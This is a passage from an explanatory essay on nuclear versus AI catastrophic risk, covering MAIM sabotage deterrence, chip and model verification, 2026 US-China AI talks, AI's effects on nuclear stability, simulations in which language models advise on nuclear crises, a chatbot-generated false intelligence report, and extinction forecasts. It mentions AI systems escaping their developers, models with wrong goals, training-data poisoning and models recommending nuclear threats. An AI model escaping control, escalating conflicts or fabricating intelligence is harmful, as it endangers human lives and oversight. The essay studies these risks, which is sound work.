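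Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to continue. That government would have to spend money on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats aimed at an intelligence recursion might push it towards safer methods. If it ignored every warning, other countries would at least know what it intended. These benefits are real but amount to slowing and observing a rival, which falls short of the assured malfunction in the proposal's name. To make stopping clearly better than continuing, the attacker would have to threaten something beyond the project, and that would bring back the danger of war.

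### The risk of a wider war

A government that sabotages a nuclear power has to consider how that power will respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a nuclear response. The United States could also promise massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres, using deterrence to protect the race to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney consider that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than sabotage without clear rules.

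If nobody can identify the saboteur, the risk of retaliation is smaller. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM still works in this case, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who carries it out. That is true of the threat to sabotage a project, but anonymity is a problem for the escalation ladder, because a small attack can serve as a warning only if the victim knows which country attacked and why. The victim might also retaliate against the wrong country.

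MAIM does have one advantage over MAD, which is that a false alarm would be less dangerous. A president who thinks missiles are on the way has minutes to decide, whereas a recursion that took months would leave time to check the evidence. A minor cyberattack launched on a false alarm would also do far less harm than a nuclear strike. The advantage would disappear if a recursion took only days, or if leaders started with the most severe attacks.

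Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead a frightened government to attack whether or not anyone had written a doctrine. This is their best argument, because states may sabotage one another even without agreed rules for doing so. But it is a stronger argument for talks and inspections than for threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever the race brings, without trying to win or restrict it.

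Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three steps and estimates each one:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage (about 60%).
- If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

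Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The 25% is only the chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI for a while. Delaney thinks whether the two countries could then avoid building superintelligence for decades would depend mostly on whether each could check what the other was doing.

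### What a rival can see

Nuclear arms control was possible partly because outsiders could count weapons and measure the material used to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses eight kilograms as a rough measure of the plutonium needed for a bomb, and inspectors can compare the amount that enters a plant with the amount that leaves. Satellites can photograph missile silos, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to check that each was keeping to the limits they agreed in 1972 without inspecting each other's bases. The table compares plutonium and missile silos with what a government would have to watch in a race to superintelligence.

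| | What outsiders can check | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Uranium and plutonium** | Quantities at declared plants | A secret plant or a small hidden stock |
| **Missiles** | Silos, and submarines in port | Stored warheads, and submarines at sea |
| **AI chips** | Output of a few specialised factories | Where the chips go after resale |
| **Data centres** | Size, heat and electricity use | What the computers are doing |
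| **Trained models** | Very little without the developer's help | Copies, thefts and new abilities |

AI chips are the closest thing to plutonium, because the largest models need so many of the best ones. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the chips' data centres give off too much heat to be easily placed underground. They suggest that governments could confirm where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres.

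But chips would be harder to limit than plutonium. They have a vast number of peaceful uses, while plutonium has few. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with fewer chips, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. A limit on chips that was safe one year might be too high two years later. Wildeford and Delaney also expect that developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites, which would be harder to find or destroy.

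Software is the hardest thing to monitor, because copying a model leaves the original untouched, while stealing plutonium leaves a shortage that an inspector may notice. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Theft might calm a race, since a country that can copy the winner's system has less reason to fear coming second. Hendrycks has described theft as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. But it would also put a dangerous system in the hands of another government, which might be less careful with it.

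Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons depend on a narrow set of facilities that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI are so closely connected that an inspector would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to check anything useful. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest that leading countries and companies form a cartel and enforce standards, such as separate hardware, that make military AI easy to recognise. This might help with weapons but would do little about an intelligence recursion, which could begin in the research department of a civilian company.

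AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on tracking a rival's progress, and that MAIM's inventors underestimate how hard this is. The inventors hope the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections. According to the MIRI essay, this is circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spies could provide some of the information, and both countries presumably have people trying to get it. But stability also depends on what leaders believe, as Karl Mueller stresses in the collection, and a false report that a rival was about to succeed could prompt an attack as easily as a true one.

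Tan expects reliable monitoring to slow a race while both countries are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time to test its system. Near the end, monitoring could speed the race up, because a country that learned its rival was a few weeks from success might deploy an unsafe system at once.

The MIRI essay concludes that governments should draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that house large numbers of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use today's safe AI systems. Inspectors could monitor chip factories and data centres more easily than automated research. However, countries would have to give up some of the medical and economic benefits of better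 AI before the danger was obvious. A missile strike on a chip factory would also be much harder to justify to the world than one on a data centre where AI was already designing its own successors.

### Talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced limits what either may build. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese government, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

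US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. If both governments keep to it, it would help meet the condition that weapons act only on human orders, but it would not stop a company from automating its research.

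The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the Chinese government might mistake the attack for the start of a sabotage campaign, and a quick explanation could prevent a response. The superpowers set up the Cold War hotline for a similar purpose in 1963, almost nine years before they agreed to limit missile defences. AI developers may automate their research in less time than that.

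Amodei has proposed rules for American companies that would apply sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

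The wait would come just before the step that MAIM is most meant to deter. It would give a company time to find out whether its new model had the wrong goals, and might give other governments time to raise an alarm. But American law would not make Chinese companies wait. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025. If the gap were still that size and only American companies waited, two waits of 90 days would use up the lead. To keep its lead, the American government would therefore need China to adopt a similar rule, and would need a way to check that Chinese companies were following it.

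## Whether AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

The United States and China, the main rivals in the race to build superintelligence, both have nuclear weapons. AI far short of superintelligence could destabilize deterrence between them by making a first strike more likely to succeed or a false alarm harder to recognize. AI could then contribute to an enormous number of deaths even if no machine had goals of its own.

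In the earlier example of a first strike, the attacker would gain 100 from victory, lose 10 by launching the strike and lose another 1,000 if the enemy retaliated. Attacking made sense only if p, the chance of disarming the enemy, was above about 0.92. AI could raise p above that level, or lead a frightened government to believe that it had.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI might combine faint signals from more sensors than human analysts could compare, and so find submarines at sea and missiles that are kept moving on trucks. This would make it less certain that a country could retaliate after a first strike, which deterrence depends on.

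Suppose a country keeps all its nuclear weapons on eight submarines, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all eight is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If AI raised the chance for each submarine to 99%, the chance of sinking all eight would rise to just over 92%, and the attack would become worthwhile. This calculation assumes that the eight hunts succeed or fail independently. If they all relied on the same AI technique, the attacker might find every submarine, or might find none once the defender had learned to fool the technique.

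Experts brought together by RAND in 2017 disagreed about whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces, according to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). One group, mostly nuclear-security specialists, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI that generates realistic fakes, thought governments would be able to hide their launchers by feeding the tracking software misleading data, to which most machine-learning methods are vulnerable. Participants in a later workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications that the software depends on.

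### Better missile defences

AI could also strengthen missile shields like those the superpowers agreed to limit in 1972. If ten warheads survive a first strike and the attacker's shield has a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that it stops all ten is about 35%. If AI improved the shield's aim enough to raise the chance for each warhead to 99%, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 90%. That would raise p and weaken the same condition of deterrence.

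Even an imperfect shield would make an attack more tempting by reducing the damage from retaliation. If that damage fell from 1,000 to 500, the attack would be worthwhile at any p above 0.85. But the defender could respond by building more warheads. If 50 warheads survived the attack instead of ten, even the improved shield would have only about a 61% chance of stopping them all.

### Attacks on command systems

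An attacker could also keep the order to fire from reaching the missiles. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into computers on the internet. Nuclear command systems are harder to reach because governments keep them largely separate from other networks.

A successful attack of this kind would raise p only until the other side restored its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. The attacker would also have to trust that its sabotage had worked, because testing it might reveal the plan. The threatened government might protect itself with something like the Soviet Perimeter system, but this would weaken the condition that weapons are used only on the orders of humans who have had time to think.

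### Less time to decide

A government that fears losing its missiles may give itself the option to launch them while under attack, as the United States did in the late 1970s. This lowers p, because the attacker may hit empty silos, but it leaves less time to check an alarm. AI could shorten that time further by producing warnings and recommendations faster than anyone can check them. A false alarm could then cause a war even if neither side had a good chance of disarming the other.

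*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two are Israel and North Korea. Bessent described a similar understanding after the Shenzhen talks. Such promises would rule out a fully automatic launch, but not one in which a president has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation.

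### Fearon's case for the defender

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so his argument has to hold for all of them.

Fearon uses "nuclear revolution" to mean that a country can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AI might make a country much richer and its army much better, but a weaker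 rival that cared more about the outcome could still outbid it.

To escape this, a country would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon argues that a first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at about the same time, using equipment and people that sometimes fail. If 2,000 steps were essential and each had a 99.99% chance of working, all would work only about 82% of the time. Nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions, so even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate p.

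The defender has cheap ways to make an attack harder. Suppose it mixes ten real launchers with 90 decoys, and the attacker cannot tell them apart. An attacker with 50 missiles would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of hitting all ten real launchers. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of each other's navies. Officers could protect their orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

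A perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a country can deliver a bomb in other ways. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders and could bring in small nuclear weapons the same way. Russia has already developed Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean on its own.

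Fearon doubts that greater intelligence would overcome these obstacles. A superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics. It could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. A brilliant weapon design would be useless until people or robots had built the factories, made the weapon and learned to use it. Fearon refuses to argue about an AI system with every ability anyone can imagine, since no policy could protect against one. He concedes that he has no answer to a system that could control the minds of leaders and officers, but he is not sure nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in that case.

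His argument is persuasive about p, but some of his countermeasures could make an accidental war more likely even while preserving a government's ability to retaliate. A bomb hidden in a rival's city might explode by accident, and its victims might not know whose it was. A missile that accepts no messages after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it off. Countermeasures also take time, and a country with a small arsenal might be vulnerable for years while it hid its launchers or built more.

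Fearon also assumes that the attacker is a government that wants to keep its cities. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people independently. The number of cities that retaliation would destroy might not matter to a misaligned system.

### When the fear is mistaken

A government may act on what it believes about an enemy's AI, even if the belief is wrong. Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They add that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than a working one. A rival might strike while it still could, before the system was finished.

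If an enemy first strike would mean a loss of 1,000, a country with a 50% chance of disarming its enemy would do better to attack only if it put the chance of being attacked above 46%. Leaders seldom have reason to think an attack is that likely in peacetime, but they might in a crisis, especially if each side saw the other preparing. If the country had an 80% chance of disarming its enemy, the threshold would fall to just over 13%.

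Fearon largely accepts this. He considers a planned first strike unlikely, but thinks two frightened governments might stumble into one during a crisis or early in a war. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Fear of AGI could start a war before anyone had built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, which they define as risks of at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. If governments believe that AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to attack a rival that is close to building it, and a stronger reason if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI that way. Rendall and colleagues also list war among the dangers of the race. If Fearon is right that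 AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear power, governments might fight such a war to prevent a conquest that would not have happened anyway.

### AI models in simulated crises

Leaders might also turn to AI for advice in a crisis, and researchers have used simulations to test what it might recommend. In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne, advanced AI models led opposing fictional countries through a nuclear crisis over many turns. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models' behaviour fitted several classic theories of strategy, but the taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain them. Threats were more likely to make the other side escalate than give way. Models under pressure sometimes reduced the violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew.

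Jensen's own team, from a Washington research institute and the company Scale AI, used a much larger set of simpler questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could escalate. In each crisis scenario, a model advised a nuclear-armed country and chose among five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and shuffled the options. Eight models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, answered each of 9,514 prompts five times.

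No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude never did. The models threatened nuclear force much more often. Across the eight models, threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both of which are Chinese. The average was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference might reflect bias or a sensible reading of how the two countries behave. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's figure by about eight percentage points and GPT's and GLM's by about four. It did not significantly increase the other models' figures.

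The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not know whether the advice was typical. More consistent models were not always more restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

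Payne's models seem less restrained than Jensen's, perhaps because they faced an opponent. A model answering a single question can't respond to a series of gradually worsening provocations.

Neither study shows how a real government would behave with AI advice. The stakes in a simulation are not real, and a model may detect that it is in a game. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a multiple-choice question is a poor imitation of real use. Their options left out consulting allies, sending a private message and asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. They also had no human answers to the same questions, so it is unclear whether 23% is high by human standards. Other researchers did compare models with national-security experts in an earlier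 war game between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

The simulations are better evidence that AI advice is unreliable than that it would lead to war. A president can reject bad advice, but that is harder when nobody realises it came from an AI system.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

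*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the mistake spread. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which made the chatbot's guess look like the work of professional analysts.

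Armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. The operation stopped only when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the error.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. It also did not say where the ship was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so there is no official account to compare with what the sources said.

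One of those sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction while the technology industry was busy with vaguer fears of rogue AI. That overstates the danger, because China might have done no more than protest, and even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If, for illustration, the boarding had carried a one in ten chance of fighting, and the fighting a one in ten chance of nuclear use, the risk of nuclear use would have been 1%, which is an alarming risk to run because of a misread cargo.

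People caught the mistake in time, as they had in the Cold War false alarms. But in 1979 NORAD could check its display against independent sensors, whereas the readers of this report could not tell from its format that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for checking the systems' output.

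### Danger without superintelligence

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin think such mistakes are only part of the problem. In a 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists titled *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they argue that existing AI could help cause a nuclear war even with people in charge. It only has to influence the information that reaches leaders who already find nuclear war hard to think about. It doesn't have to launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm.

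One reason they find it hard is what psychologists call psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. They could support a nuclear strike on a city, which would end the war sooner and save American troops. The strike had 31.6% support when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6%, from a separate group, when it would kill two million.

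The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill two million people fell to 5.1%, but total support for one strike or the other rose to 40% because the smaller strike now looked moderate. A longer list of nuclear options could affect a president in the same way, whether military planners or an AI system drew it up.

Everyone in the experiment had explicit casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin argue that making AI more accurate would not be enough. They imagine an AI system that correctly reports that an enemy's mobile missiles are moving. A worried official may see this as preparation for something worse, when the enemy may only be hiding the missiles because it is worried too. Officials who receive more warnings than they can take in have less chance to consider the innocent explanation. Slovic and Lin want institutions to protect leaders from their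 worst impulses when AI puts them under pressure to act.

The experiment is good evidence that people judge large numbers of deaths badly, but it did not test AI. Its participants were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, while a president would have advisers and much more to lose. It is plausible that AI would make such errors worse, and the false report about the Chinese ship supports part of that claim, but nobody has measured the effect.

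The results also suggest that people are a poor benchmark for restraint. The models in Jensen's tests chose to use nuclear weapons far less often than the American participants did, though the questions were too different for a fair comparison.

### Whether AI could make crises safer

Geist and Lohn suggest that a well-tested AI adviser could reduce human error and help rivals understand each other's actions. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps expects AGI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings once it arrives. She thinks the greater danger is a long period before then, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do.

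Fearon is more doubtful about prediction, because AI systems have no large record of wars between nuclear powers to learn from. They could build better simulations, but it would be hard to know whether their forecasts had become more accurate or only more convincing.

AI could be more useful for checking alarms. In 1979 NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way, and a missile takes only about half an hour to cross from one superpower to the other. Software that did the same check in one minute would give a president seven more minutes to think.

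The benefit depends on keeping the checks independent. If satellites and radars each have a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a given night, the chance that both do so by coincidence is 1 in 10,000. If one AI model interprets the data from both, a single error could set off both alarms, raising the chance to as much as 1 in 100. An enemy could also corrupt the model's training data or feed it false signals, a risk that worried many of the experts at the RAND workshops.

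A government could limit this danger by using AI only to question alarms, never to confirm them. The system might then wrongly dismiss a real attack, but a country with submarines safely at sea could still retaliate after the first warheads landed.

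## How large the two risks are judged to be

Every estimate of the chance that nuclear war or AI will end humanity is a matter of judgement, because neither has done so before. The estimates also cover different outcomes (mass death, existential catastrophe and extinction), and one person can give very different figures for the three without contradiction.

### The main estimates

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI, which is a hundred times higher.

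In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years ahead. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist saw a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, counting all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, gives separate figures for AI and nuclear war.

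*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to judge the long-run effect on humanity. The median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

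The most widely read estimates came out in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026) and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

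Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists earlier estimates by better-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20%. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

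The table compares these figures. Group figures are medians, and a dash means the person or group gave no figure.

| Who | Date of estimate | Period | Outcome | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | To 2120 | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 10% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 4% | 2.13% |
| Specialists in the tournament | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 8% | 12% |
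| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Specialists in the tournament | 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.55% | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Long run, if machines surpass people at every task | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | – | 5% |
| Amodei | 2025 | Not given | Things go "really, really badly" | – | 25% |
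| Hinton | Reported in 2026 | Not given | Extinction | – | 10–20% |
| Musk | Reported in 2026 | Not given | Not defined | – | Up to 20% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Ten years | Extinction | – | Over 10% |

Many of these figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's 10% covers one decade, while the 3% that AI specialists gave in 2022 covers the period to 2100. A risk of 10% per decade that continued until 2100 would add up to about 54%, but if Hubinger expects most of the danger to fall in the next few years, his figure for the whole century could be much closer to 10%. Amodei's 25% could include disasters that leave almost everyone alive.

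"Catastrophe" also has more than one meaning. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts and superforecasters about a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as one that killed at least 10 million people. The tournament's threshold was about 80 times as high. The 1.2% yearly risk from Laplace's rule covers any nuclear use, even a single small bomb, so it is not an estimate of catastrophe under either definition.

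Newer surveys mostly cover people who already work on these risks. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential security gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and one respondent put extinction by itself below 10%.

Few surveys have asked researchers to compare the two dangers directly. In one from 2022, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree with this and still think such a catastrophe very unlikely.

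### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters. Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and explaining them to teammates. The organisers offered money for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

Accuracy was difficult to reward because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. For questions that ran beyond 2030, the organisers asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. They hoped that people who were good at this would also be good at judging the distant future. There is some evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also forecast events well over short periods, but little evidence about long ones.

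The best fifth of the superforecasters on this measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The best fifth of the AI specialists, only five people, put it at 0.24%. These low figures deserve some extra weight, but perhaps not much. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, and their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers.

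In their written explanations, the teams argued mostly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. The more sceptical participants pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, where an AI system would gain little by targeting them. They also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger. Others thought people would hand those systems over to AI because it would run them much more efficiently.

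### Why few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence carefully. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when their forecasts won't be tested for decades. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

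That pattern is consistent with bias, but it could also arise without bias if the danger begins only when AI surpasses people. Someone who expects a disaster in 2050 would then have no reason to predict an unusual 2024, so two people could agree about every early sign and disagree about whether a disaster will follow.

The format probably also made it harder for participants to persuade each other. They wrote comments to teammates who were mostly anonymous, and one remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by the time they came. Another had wanted to arrange calls to find out where people really disagreed. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which removed many of the people who might have persuaded the other side.

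### How the early AI forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of AI ability, superforecasters had on average given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

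The specialists did better on the AI questions, but this does not show that they are right about extinction. Across all the questions the organisers could score, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members of both did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. The organisers also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk.

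The superforecasters gave low figures partly because they doubted AGI would come soon. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament, but on this assumption they put it at 1%. The specialists' figure rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now expects AGI well before 2070 should, by the group's own reasoning, be closer to 1% than to the original 0.38%. This is one reason to treat the estimates of 2022 and 2023 as out of date. Estimates of nuclear risk from those years are out of date for other reasons, such as the later fighting between India and Pakistan.

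### How the outcome changes the ranking

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their figures for extinction by those for such a catastrophe suggests that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. This fits the famine studies, in which about a billion people survive even the largest nuclear war.

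Anyone who cares about both outcomes has to decide how much worse extinction is. Suppose it is *w* times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors. After subtracting extinctions from the totals for catastrophe, the expected harm from each danger is proportional to:

- 3.926 + 0.074*w* for nuclear war
- 1.75 + 0.38*w* for AI

The two are equal when *w* is about 7.1. Below that, nuclear war is the greater danger, and above it AI is.

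If only the number of deaths matters, *w* is below 7.1 whenever the average catastrophe with survivors kills more than about 14% of humanity, because extinction kills everyone. In the worst famine scenarios, a nuclear war would kill far more than that, which would make nuclear war the greater danger. But for someone who agrees with Bostrom that extinction also destroys everything humanity could have become, *w* might be in the millions, and AI would clearly be the greater danger.

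By the specialists' estimates, AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause either outcome. However, AI specialists estimated the risk from AI and nuclear specialists estimated the risk from nuclear war, and people may overrate the danger they study. That doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's nuclear and biological specialists, taken together, put the probability of extinction from AI at 2%. This is still well above the 0.55% that nuclear specialists gave for nuclear war.

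### Whether the percentages mean anything

Gunitsky, who doubts that AI can be deterred, also objects to these percentages because they turn uncertainty into false precision. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that nobody has a track record of forecasting the end of humanity. By contrast, a superforecaster's 17% chance of a ceasefire is useful because the same person has given hundreds of other events a 17% chance, and about 17% of them have happened.

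The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave answers about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. But even a much smaller effect could lower a 3% estimate to 0.03%.

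AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Those surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

The best reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A government that lets a company train a more capable model has in effect judged the risk acceptable, even if no official writes down a percentage. Writing one down at least lets other people ask where it came from. The decision may not require a precise estimate either. If a government would refuse any project with more than a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, it should refuse whether the risk is 0.38% or 10%.

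The tournament's participants also agreed more on priorities than on probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when asked to divide $50 billion, assuming nobody was yet spending anything, superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. They may have thought that AI was more neglected but that nuclear weapons deserved more money overall.

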